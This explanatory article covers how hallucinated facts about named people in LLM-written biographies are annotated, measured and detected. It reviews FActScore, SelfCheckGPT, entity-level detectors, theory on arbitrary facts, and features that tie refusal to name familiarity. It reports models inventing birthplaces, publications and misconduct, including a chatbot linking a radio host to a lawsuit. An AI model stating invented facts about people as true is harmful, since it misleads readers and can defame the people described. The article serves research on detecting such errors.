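# Entity-level hallucinations in generated biographies: how factual errors about named people are annotated and detected

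## Generated biographies and the vocabulary of factual error

Large language models, computer programs that write by predicting text, can mix true and false details in a single sentence of a biography, such as a correct birth date and an invented birthplace. Researchers call the invented details hallucinations. They use the term entity-level hallucinations when they try to tie the error to one name, place, date or similar item, instead of marking the whole sentence or biography as wrong.

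Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities reflect statistics from training, first on a huge body of text and then on material that shapes the model into an assistant. This process does not include looking anything up. If the training text often gave a person's birthplace, the right town will tend to get most of the probability after the words "was born in". If the training text rarely mentioned the birthplace, several plausible towns share the probability, and the sentence reads just as smoothly when the chosen town is wrong.

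In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that fitting a model to the distribution of language is enough to produce errors, even if the training text contains none. They do not blame word-by-word generation, since people also produce one word at a time.

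Many systems add web search: the software fetches passages and places them in the model's input, so that the next token depends on them as well as on training. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company ran the same biography requests with browsing on and off, and had its model o3 list and fact-check the claims. Without browsing, o3 got 24.2% of its claims wrong and the newer gpt-5-thinking 3.7%, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing the rates fell to 5.7% and 1.0%, as OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows. So search cut the error rate by about three quarters in both models and brought neither to zero. (o3 was grading its own biographies here, which is not ideal, although it had the web to check against.)

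### Why researchers ask for biographies

The standard request is "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used it to ask three systems about 183 people from Wikidata, a public database, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. They chose biographies because the claims are specific and objective, and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself. Biographies are also dense, with ChatGPT's averaging about 155 words and containing, by the paper's count, nearly 35 separate pieces of information.

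Biographies are also useful because their subjects come from every country and profession, and range from the very famous to people whom the training text barely mentions. The share of pieces of information in ChatGPT's biographies that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, add a practical reason to study biographies. People often type names into search engines, so they will probably ask language models about named people too.

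Studies still use the request, with variations that change what they measure. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) adds instructions to include only facts the model is confident of and to keep each sentence to one fact, which invites shorter and safer biographies than the bare request does. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro biographies of 524 computer scientists but checks them in the opposite direction, starting from a list of collected facts about each person and measuring how many of them the biography is consistent with. An invented award would not change that figure if none of the collected facts had any bearing on it.

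*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) covers a subject at the obscure end, a researcher who asked some thirty models for a biography of himself and checked the answers from first-hand knowledge. Thirteen models produced no false facts, while gpt-oss-20b produced at least ten. Length may explain some of this difference, because a raw count of errors favours models that write little. The extremes fit this explanation, since gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest answer and gpt-5-nano, one of the thirteen, wrote the shortest, at an eighth of the length.

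### An invented example

Suppose that a model writes this about a musician:

> Ilse Varga, born on 4 May 1951 in Graz, led the Danube Radio Orchestra from 1988 to 1996 and won the Halm Prize.

A reference page gives the following:

> Born on 4 May 1951 in Linz; played first violin in the Danube Radio Orchestra from 1988 to 1996.

The page does not mention a prize. Varga, the orchestra and the prize are fictitious, so the errors do not spread falsehoods about a real person.

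If the page is accurate as far as it goes, the sentence contains a true date, a false place, a false relation and a claim the page doesn't mention. The false place is the simple case, because replacing Graz with Linz would correct it. The false relation is harder to point at, because Varga, the orchestra and the years all match the page and the mistake lies in how the sentence connects them. ("Led" here means that she directed the orchestra, although British musicians call the principal first violinist the "leader".) Varga may have won the Halm Prize even though the page doesn't mention it.

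### Two senses of "hallucination"

A hallucination can mean either a plausible statement that is false or a statement that a chosen source does not support, whether or not it is true. The false birthplace, Graz, is a hallucination in both senses. The claim that Varga won the Halm Prize is one only in the second sense, unless further evidence shows that it is false. If the reference page had misprinted the birthplace as Graz, the source would support the false claim, which would then be a hallucination only in the first sense.

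The second sense is the older one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers studying summarization then applied it to any content missing from the source document, even if correct. "Hallucination" came to mean a factual error in general only later, as people began to ask models questions without supplying a document. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that every use of the word assumes a reference "world", which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown relative to that world.

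For biographies, the reference source is typically the subject's Wikipedia article or a set of web search results. The source may support a claim, contradict it, or not mention it. Definitions differ on how to treat unmentioned claims. Liu and colleagues count only false claims as hallucinations and would mark the Halm Prize as unknown. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, includes among its "factuality hallucinations" content that appears factual but that no known evidence can verify, which would include the prize. Min and colleagues judge only whether a given source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true in general, and label both contradicted and unmentioned claims "Not-supported".

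Some work switches between the senses without much notice. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as plausible content that is factually incorrect, but its data also count an item as hallucinated when the search found insufficient information. That choice is defensible for training a detector, though it means the paper's figures concern unsupported items, some of which may be true.

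The chosen source could also be the model's own training data. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to reserve "hallucination" for output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, and to call errors about the world failures of factuality. In their example, a model trained on data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. The answer is wrong but, on their definition, not hallucinated. The distinction is useful for repairing a model, because outdated facts and made-up ones need different remedies. It is hard for outsiders to apply, because few people can inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it.

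### Three things called an "entity"

Papers on generated biographies use "entity" for at least three things, sometimes on the same page.

The *subject* is the person whose biography the model was asked to write, Ilse Varga in the example. Min and colleagues call these people "entities" and use the same label for the name slot in their prompt.

A *named entity* is a person, place, organisation, date, title or similar item that a text names. Varga's sentence has six, if dates and periods count: her name, her birth date, Graz, the orchestra, the years 1988 to 1996 and the prize. Chiang and Lee define a named entity as a real-world object that a proper noun can denote, and distinguish it from a *mention*, the place in a text that refers to it. They also distinguish the real entity from the individual a reader perceives. If a biography merges two people who share a name, the reader perceives one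 individual where there are two entities.

The *annotation unit* is the stretch of text that receives one true-or-false label. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) call these units entities, though many are not names. They include "strategic thinking" and even prepositions and conjunctions. Their dataset, HalluEntity, divides 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 units averaging 1.63 words, and about three quarters of the tokens lie outside any named entity. Obeso and colleagues use "entity" in a more ordinary sense, targeting names, organisations, locations, dates and citations. A word such as "led" can therefore count as an entity in one dataset but not in another, so two percentages of "hallucinated entities" may not be comparable.

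### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector gives each item a score, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be false. The terms for evaluating detectors come from medical and statistical testing, and they can be confusing at first because the "positive" items are the false ones. A false positive is a true statement that the detector flags as false.

Take ten items from a biography, three of them false, and rank them by score:

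| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The item is in fact | false | true | false | true | true | false | true | true | true | true |

Suppose the detector flags the top four items. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are false, here 2 of 4, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of false items that the detector flags, here 2 of 3, or 67%. The *false positive rate* is the share of true items that it flags, here 2 of 7, or 29%. Flagging additional items never lowers recall or the false positive rate.

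Models with the same recall can differ widely in precision. Monperrus gave several models a list of known falsehoods about himself and asked them to identify which ones each biography contained. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both had a recall of 87.5%, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 65% and Gemini 3 Pro had a precision of 99%.

A low false positive rate does not guarantee good precision. Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages to test the system that produces their labels. The system caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 15 of the 100 entities in a text were false, the system would flag about 12 entities correctly and 13 wrongly.

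All three measures depend on where the detector's user sets the threshold. Two others summarise the whole ranking. *AUROC* is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with a tie counting as half. The three false and seven true items form 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. The false item at rank 1 ranks above all seven true items, the one at rank 3 above six and the one at rank 6 above four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

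*AUPRC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each false item in the ranking. In the example, these values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their average is 0.72. On a long list, a random ranking scores about the share of false items, which is 0.3 for this mix, so the chance level is not fixed at 0.5.

AUROC and AUPRC diverge when errors are rare. If each true item appears ten times with the same score, there are 3 false items and 70 true ones. AUROC stays at 0.81, but AUPRC drops to 0.42, against a chance level of about 0.04. Precision at the old threshold falls from 50% to 9%, since 20 of the 22 flagged items are now true. Yeh and colleagues favour AUPRC for a similar reason, because it doesn't reward a detector for correctly passing over true items, many of which in their data are uninformative words such as prepositions.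 About 15% of their units are hallucinated, so an AUPRC of 0.15 on that dataset is no better than guessing.

In this literature, "precision" also has a separate meaning that applies to the biography rather than the detector. Min and colleagues break a biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each state one piece of information, and define its factual precision, or FActScore, as the share of these facts that the reference source supports. FActScore has no matching recall measure, so a model that declines to write about difficult subjects, or writes three safe sentences about each, can score higher than one that attempts full biographies.

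## Why false facts about named people are a class of their own

Generated text about rivers, films and proteins also contains wrong dates and places, so treating errors about people separately needs a justification. The usual one has four premises. Biographical details are arbitrary, so a model cannot infer them. A model can recognise a name without having the facts that go with it. Errors become more common as the subject gets more obscure and as the biography goes on. A false claim about a person can harm that person. Each premise has its own objection, and all four face the broader objection that errors about people are only an instance of the general problem of rare facts.

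### Biographical details are arbitrary

A model that has learned to add can answer sums that never appeared in its training text, but it has no comparable way to work out a person's birthday. Knowing that a musician comes from Linz and plays the violin does not make 4 May a more likely birthday than 5 May, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues call such details arbitrary facts, and prove a lower limit on how often a *base model* gets them wrong (a base model has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training).

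Kalai and colleagues start their proof from an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. The statements are an even mixture of true ones from the training text and random errors. Any base model can classify them by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and invalid otherwise. The proof shows that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the classifier can do little better than chance, which is an error rate of one half. Doubling that gives an error rate of about one, so the model will almost always be wrong when it states that birthday.

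The next step is to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing does this using the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose the text contains ten statements of birthdays: four about one celebrity, three about another, and one each about three other people. The *singleton rate* is 3 in 10, so Turing's method puts the chance that the next statement is about somebody new at about 30%. If many people appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The people mentioned once are used only to make this estimate. A model may have memorised their birthdays, and the errors in the proof come from the people who are missing.

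For *N* training statements, the theorem gives the following limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*W* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, leaving a minimum error rate of about 18%. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate, or 20.1% with 100 million statements. For large training sets, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated base model can achieve.

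This theorem defines calibration fairly narrowly. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers above the threshold and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would fit the text better.

The proof also makes some strong assumptions: the training text contains no false statements, there is only one way to write each fact, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. But they also assume that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and real biographies often break this assumption in ways that help the model guess correctly. For example, a name like Ilse Varga suggests Central Europe, and a connection to an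 orchestra in Austria makes an Austrian birthplace more likely.

If a model can narrow a scientist's university down to ten candidates, *W* is 9 and the second term subtracts 22 percentage points. This cancels out a singleton rate of 20%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. It is therefore informative about birthdays but much less so about details with a handful of likely values. Models still get such details wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, and they placed the degree at three different universities.

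A more basic objection is that a model could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues agree, and write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. It is badly calibrated in the sense above, but later training can sacrifice calibration for fewer errors. They blame benchmark scoring for why this hasn't happened enough. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and deducting nine points for each error. The same guess would then lose almost nine points on average.

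Declining to answer can greatly reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues discuss results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The two models answered almost the same share correctly (24% and 22%), so the threefold difference in errors came almost entirely from declining. The arbitrariness of birthdays explains why a model lacks the answer, but not why it gives one anyway.

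It also fails to explain errors about well-documented people. Kalai and Vempala (2023) found in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. They give references to books and articles as an example, and note that invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. If a model makes up a famous researcher's publications, the cause is probably something other than missing text.

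### Recognising a name is not knowing the facts

One possible reason false facts about named people are a class of their own is the mechanism that determines whether a model declines to answer. Assistants often refuse questions about people who don't exist, so some part of their computation must separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for that part in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google.

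They gathered basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model fill in facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Next they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) at the last token of each name. Raw activations are hard to interpret, so they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns, usually called features, from a large dictionary.

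For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. Some features separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name, and the best of them were in the model's middle layers. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". As a check, they tried the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. The unknown-name features were more active on these titles, and the known-name features were less active.

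A feature can track familiarity without affecting the answer, so the researchers also intervened on the features. They asked the assistant version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature to its activations pushed the refusal rate to almost 100%. Changing the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature cut refusals sharply. In one example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player, but invented an answer when the researchers added the known-name feature. Across all 100 questions, however, adding that feature lowered refusals only slightly. The interventions also had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

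The unknown-name feature works partly through the model's attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads normally carry facts from the person's name to the place where the answer will go. The feature reduces these heads' attention to the name, so they carry less information from it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They attribute the error to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written.

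In the Gemma study, the strong effect comes from a feature for unfamiliar names that triggers a refusal, while in the Claude study, familiarity with the name suppresses a default refusal. In both cases, whether the model refuses depends on the name rather than the particular fact requested, so it may give a date of birth for a familiar person even if that date never appeared in its training data.

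The evidence covers that situation only partly. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the names in between, which removed the people about whom the model knows a little. These are the people whose names it is most likely to recognize without knowing the relevant facts. The Karpathy question is such a case, but it is only one worked example. The studies make a good case that such a switch exists, and a weaker one that it causes a large share of errors about well-known people.

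One could also object that this isn't specific to people. The same features responded to films, cities and songs, so they separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. People matter here mainly because a biography requires many facts about one name. If the model treats the name as familiar at the start, it can invent something wherever its knowledge has a gap.

### Errors follow rarity and position

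In tests, models wrote more accurate biographies of famous people than of obscure ones, even if familiarity with a name makes a model less likely to hold back. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as subjects became rarer. Min and colleagues measured rarity by how often a person appeared in pretraining text, and found a similar decline in all three systems they tested.

These results are compatible. A model is missing fewer facts about famous people, which lowers its overall error rate, while the switch affects what the model does when it is missing a fact. Testing the switch's effect would require error rates on missing facts alone, for people of varying fame. Neither Min and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues measured this.

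Access to a search engine helped less than expected with obscure subjects. Wikipedia supported 71.5% of the facts from PerplexityAI, a search-based system, against 58.3% for ChatGPT and 42.5% for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. But PerplexityAI's score fell by half as subjects became rarer, whereas earlier studies of short questions had found that models with retrieval coped well with rare subjects. Every subject had a Wikipedia page, so a system that copied from the right page should have scored close to 100%. One plausible reason is that a search for an obscure name returns more material about other people and fewer useful pages about the right one, though Min and colleagues did not test this.

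Precision also fell as the biographies went on, again in all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest two causes. Biographies usually open with details such as nationality and profession, which appear often in the training text, and give rarer details later. Errors may also propagate because each new sentence depends on the text before it, so a model that has invented a film career for someone may go on to invent film titles.

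The annotations contain some evidence of propagation. Annotators marked roughly 14% of InstructGPT's facts and 10% of ChatGPT's as irrelevant, mostly because they depended on earlier unsupported claims. But the decline could also come from the order in which people write biographies, and the study does not measure how much each factor contributes. Separating the two would require asking for the same facts in a different order. If the order of topics explains most of the decline, the position effect is mostly another instance of the rarity effect.

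All of these figures describe systems from 2023 and are now out of date, though the pattern they show may well have lasted.

### More recent error rates

The most direct later measurements come from PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions and publicly available answers about people. OpenAI reports the share of questions a model answers correctly and the share answered incorrectly, which OpenAI calls the hallucination rate. The most recent detailed results, from tests without web access, are in the August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open models. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two, assuming that any question answered neither correctly nor incorrectly went unanswered.

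| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer | Incorrect, as a share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 77% |

The two gpt-oss models have similar hallucination rates, but the smaller one got only about half as many questions right and kept its errors down by leaving more questions unanswered. A user should expect about three in four of its answers to be wrong.

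Comparisons between system cards are less reliable. The earlier card for o3 and o4-mini gave hallucination rates of 48% for o4-mini, 33% for o3 and 16% for the older o1, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. The two cards' figures for o4-mini therefore differ by 12 points on nominally the same test. The questions, instructions or grading may have changed, so a gap of that size between cards is not good evidence that one model is better than another. For another set of models that OpenAI tested, eWeek reported PersonQA hallucination rates from 13% to 52%.

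The hallucination sections of OpenAI's 2026 cards use other tests and contain no PersonQA results. In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) used three sets of prompts: ordinary conversations heavy in facts, flagged failures, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, the updated Sol had an error rate about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used only flagged conversations and reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

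OpenAI chose these prompts because they are difficult, and it warns that the resulting rates do not represent normal use. The rates do show that newer models make fewer factual errors than their predecessors. Some of this improvement very likely extends to questions about people, so the 2025 PersonQA rates probably overstate how often current models make errors. The 2026 cards do not show by how much.

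For whole biographies, the best recent figures remain gpt-5-thinking's error rates of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. When rates are this low, even a few grading mistakes can change them substantially. In a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had people check its automatic grader's verdicts, and they agreed 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more errors than the people did. That is some reassurance that the grader doesn't undercount errors, but it doesn't establish that a measured rate of 1.0% is accurate to within a point.

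A low error rate per claim can also leave many biographies with at least one error. Suppose a biography makes 35 claims, about as many as ChatGPT's did in 2023, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false. Then 30% of biographies contain at least one false claim. If the chance is 3.7% per claim, 73% do. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower both figures, but readers still can't rely on getting a biography with no false claims.

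### The error attaches to someone it can harm

A wrong statement about a living person may mislead a reader, as a wrong melting point may, but it can also harm the person it describes, who may never have used the model or seen the text. Courts have begun to consider who is responsible.

*Walters v. OpenAI*, in the US state of Georgia, began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The output named Mark Walters, a radio host who had no part in the lawsuit, as a party to it and attributed misconduct to him. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the other signs that it was unreliable. The judge also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor damages.

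A suit against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further. It concerns statements about him from Google's AI tools that he says are false and defamatory. Google tried to have the case thrown out but failed on 24 July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The Delaware judge allowed claims of emotional distress to go on to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence, according to Fox News' *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* (2026). The ruling does not settle whether Google is liable.

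One difficulty in such cases is the standard of fault. To win a defamation case in the United States, a public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is hard to apply to a sentence that a program composed on request and no employee read beforehand. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses an unusual theory for proving actual malice in the Starbuck suit, in which the chatbot's own output allegedly supplies evidence against Google. Taken alone, such output seems weak evidence of what a company knew, because a model that can invent facts about an activist can also invent them about its developer.

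Defamatory errors differ from other errors in the harm they cause, but probably not in their mechanism, since a model produces a false conviction and a false birthplace by the same process. Nor is the harm limited to people, because companies also have reputations to lose. The harm still matters for measurement. FActScore gives every atomic fact the same weight, so an invented crime lowers a biography's score exactly as much as a wrong graduation year. OpenAI's "high stakes" prompts of August 2026 cover medicine, law and finance, with no separate category for damaging claims about people. A developer could halve the average error rate without removing any of the errors that lead to lawsuits, and neither measure would show this.

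### Whether this is only the rare-fact problem

A sceptic could accept most of this and still deny that the problem is specific to people. Kalai and colleagues chose birthdays as an example, but their theorem would apply equally to locomotive serial numbers. The decline with rarity also matches earlier findings on many kinds of short factual questions.

The GPT-5 card allows a rough test, because OpenAI graded biographies the same way as two prompt sets from the LongFact benchmark, one about broad concepts and one about specific objects, such as places or people. Without browsing, all seven models in OpenAI's chart did worst on biographies, with error rates two to five times as high as on the objects set. At first sight, this suggests that people are an especially hard subject for models.

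With browsing on, however, the difference almost disappears. OpenAI charted five models in this setting, and their error rates on biographies were only about 10% to 25% higher than on the objects. For gpt-5-thinking the figures were 1.0% and 0.8%. If facts about people were difficult for some reason of their own, looking them up should not have removed so much of the gap. The rare-fact account predicts this result, since search supplies whatever the training text lacked. (The comparison is not clean. Some of the LongFact questions are about people too, and the FActScore subjects include many obscure ones by design.)

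The PersonQA results are consistent with this. All three models in the gpt-oss card hallucinated less often on PersonQA than on SimpleQA, which covers a wide range of topics. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 49% on PersonQA and 78% on SimpleQA. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so this does not show that people are easier than other subjects, but it gives no sign that they are harder. The sceptic's view of how often models err seems mostly right to me.

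Rarity is a weaker explanation of which errors go uncaught. It predicts that a model will do badly on an obscure violinist, and a reader can allow for that. The recognition studies describe a different failure, in which a familiar name leads a model to give an answer it should have withheld. This can also happen with a film or a city, but the subject's rarity alone doesn't explain it. The potential for harm doesn't depend on rarity either, since a false accusation can hurt a celebrity or a private citizen.

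A detector that estimated risk only from the subject's fame would flag a little-known violinist's whole biography, including the true parts, and would miss an invented paper in a famous researcher's biography. To catch the invented paper without flagging the true statements about the violinist, a detector needs labels for individual claims.

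## Sentence, atomic-fact, span and entity labels compared

To label claims one by one, researchers have to decide how much text a single label covers. They mostly choose among four units:

- A *sentence label* is one verdict on a whole sentence of the generated text.
- An *atomic-fact label* is a verdict on one atomic fact, which someone first has to rewrite from the generated text.
- A *span label* marks any run of consecutive words or characters that an annotator considers wrong. Whatever the annotator leaves unmarked counts as correct.
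- An *entity label* is a verdict on one entity in the text. The annotator finds the entities first and then judges each one.

Each scheme labels the sentence about Ilse Varga differently. The sentence has a correct birth date, a wrong birthplace, a false claim that she led the orchestra and an unmentioned prize. The entity row below uses only named entities.

| Unit | Labels for the Varga sentence | What it keeps | What it loses |
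| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | The whole sentence: partly inaccurate | The original wording and context | Which details are wrong, and how many |
| Atomic fact | Born on 4 May 1951: supported. Born in Graz: not supported. Led the orchestra: not supported. Led it from 1988 to 1996: irrelevant, because she didn't lead it. Won the Halm Prize: not supported | Every claim, including the false relation | The position of each error in the original text |
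| Span | Marked: "Graz", "led", "won the Halm Prize" | The position of each error, whatever its part of speech | The claim that the marked words belong to, and any fixed rule for where an error starts and ends |
| Entity | True: Ilse Varga, 4 May 1951, Danube Radio Orchestra, 1988 to 1996. False: Graz, Halm Prize | The position of each error, with boundaries that are fairly easy to agree on | The false relation, since "led" names nothing |

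All four rows treat the prize as an error, following the common practice of merging contradicted and unmentioned claims.

### Sentence labels

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) labelled an early set of generated biographies in *SELFCHECKGPT* to test a detector of the same name. They took 238 subjects from the longest fifth of articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia openings, to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 then wrote a "Wikipedia passage" about each subject, and annotators gave each of the 1,908 resulting sentences one of three labels.

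| Label | Score | Definition | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major inaccurate | 1 | Entirely hallucinated, in the sense of being unrelated to the topic | 761 (39.9%) |
| Minor inaccurate | 0.5 | Contains some non-factual information but is related to the topic | 631 (33.1%) |
| Accurate | 0 | The information is accurate | 516 (27.0%) |

The label "minor inaccurate" is misleading because these definitions base it on relevance, not on how serious the error is. A sentence with one wrong digit in a date gets this label. Read literally, the definitions also give it to "Varga went to prison for fraud", which is entirely false but is about Varga. Manakul and colleagues make the problem worse by scoring each minor inaccurate sentence 0.5 and averaging the sentence scores over the passage, because two sentences with a small error each then count the same as one accurate sentence and one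 complete fabrication.

Annotators also found the distinction hard to apply. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.595, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging the two inaccurate labels raised kappa to 0.748. If those 201 sentences had the same mix of labels as the full set, the annotators agreed on whether a sentence contained an error in about 90% of cases, but on the exact label in only about 73%. Where they disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the worse label, which pushes the totals slightly towards "inaccurate".

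Without a middle label for partly supported sentences, one false detail makes the whole sentence false, so error rates look much higher than they do fact by fact. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. With 4.4 facts in a sentence and an independent 10% chance of error in each, about 37% of sentences would be labelled false. The choice of unit can also change the size of a trend. PerplexityAI's precision fell by half from common to rare subjects when Min and colleagues counted facts, and by 64% when they counted sentences.

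Sentence labels are still used, mostly to check answers against documents supplied to the model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark with four sentence labels: Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned and Supplementary. The Varga sentence is partly supported, partly contradicted and partly not mentioned, so annotators would need a rule for which label takes priority. Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators on that project were right only about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two annotators agreed.

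A sentence label doesn't show which words are false, and that information is hard to recover later. *CORTEX* (2026) needed a label for every token, but one of its two datasets had labels only for sentences, so the researchers marked every token of a false sentence as hallucinated. Applied to the Varga sentence, that rule would mark all 23 words, including her name and her correct date of birth. Training on such labels gives a detector thousands of examples of true words marked false. Sentence labels are good enough for deciding which parts of a biography a person should check, but they are a poor basis for showing that person what is wrong.

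### Atomic facts and FActScore

FActScore gives partial credit without a vague middle label. Min and colleagues compute the share of supported facts in each biography, then average over the *n* biographies that the model writes:

FActScore = (1/*n*) × Σ (supported facts in biography *i* ÷ all atomic facts in biography *i*)

The average excludes refusals. When split into facts as in the table above, the Varga sentence has one supported fact out of five, so it would score 20%.

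For the human evaluation, Min and colleagues drew 183 people evenly from 20 groups, defined by five levels of fame and four regions of the world. This gives obscure people far more weight than they would have in ordinary use. InstructGPT first split each sentence of the biographies into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the results, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A different group of annotators, who had listed fact-checking as their expertise and passed a two-hour test, then checked each fact against English Wikipedia.

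Besides *Supported* and *Not-supported*, annotators could label a fact *Irrelevant* if it did not belong in the biography, for instance because it elaborated on an earlier unsupported fact. Annotation cost about $4 per biography. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

These were the results in 2023. The last column is a recalculation from the published percentages.

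| System | Facts per biography | Irrelevant facts | FActScore | Approximate score without irrelevant facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 14% | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 10% | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 16% | 71.5% | 85% |

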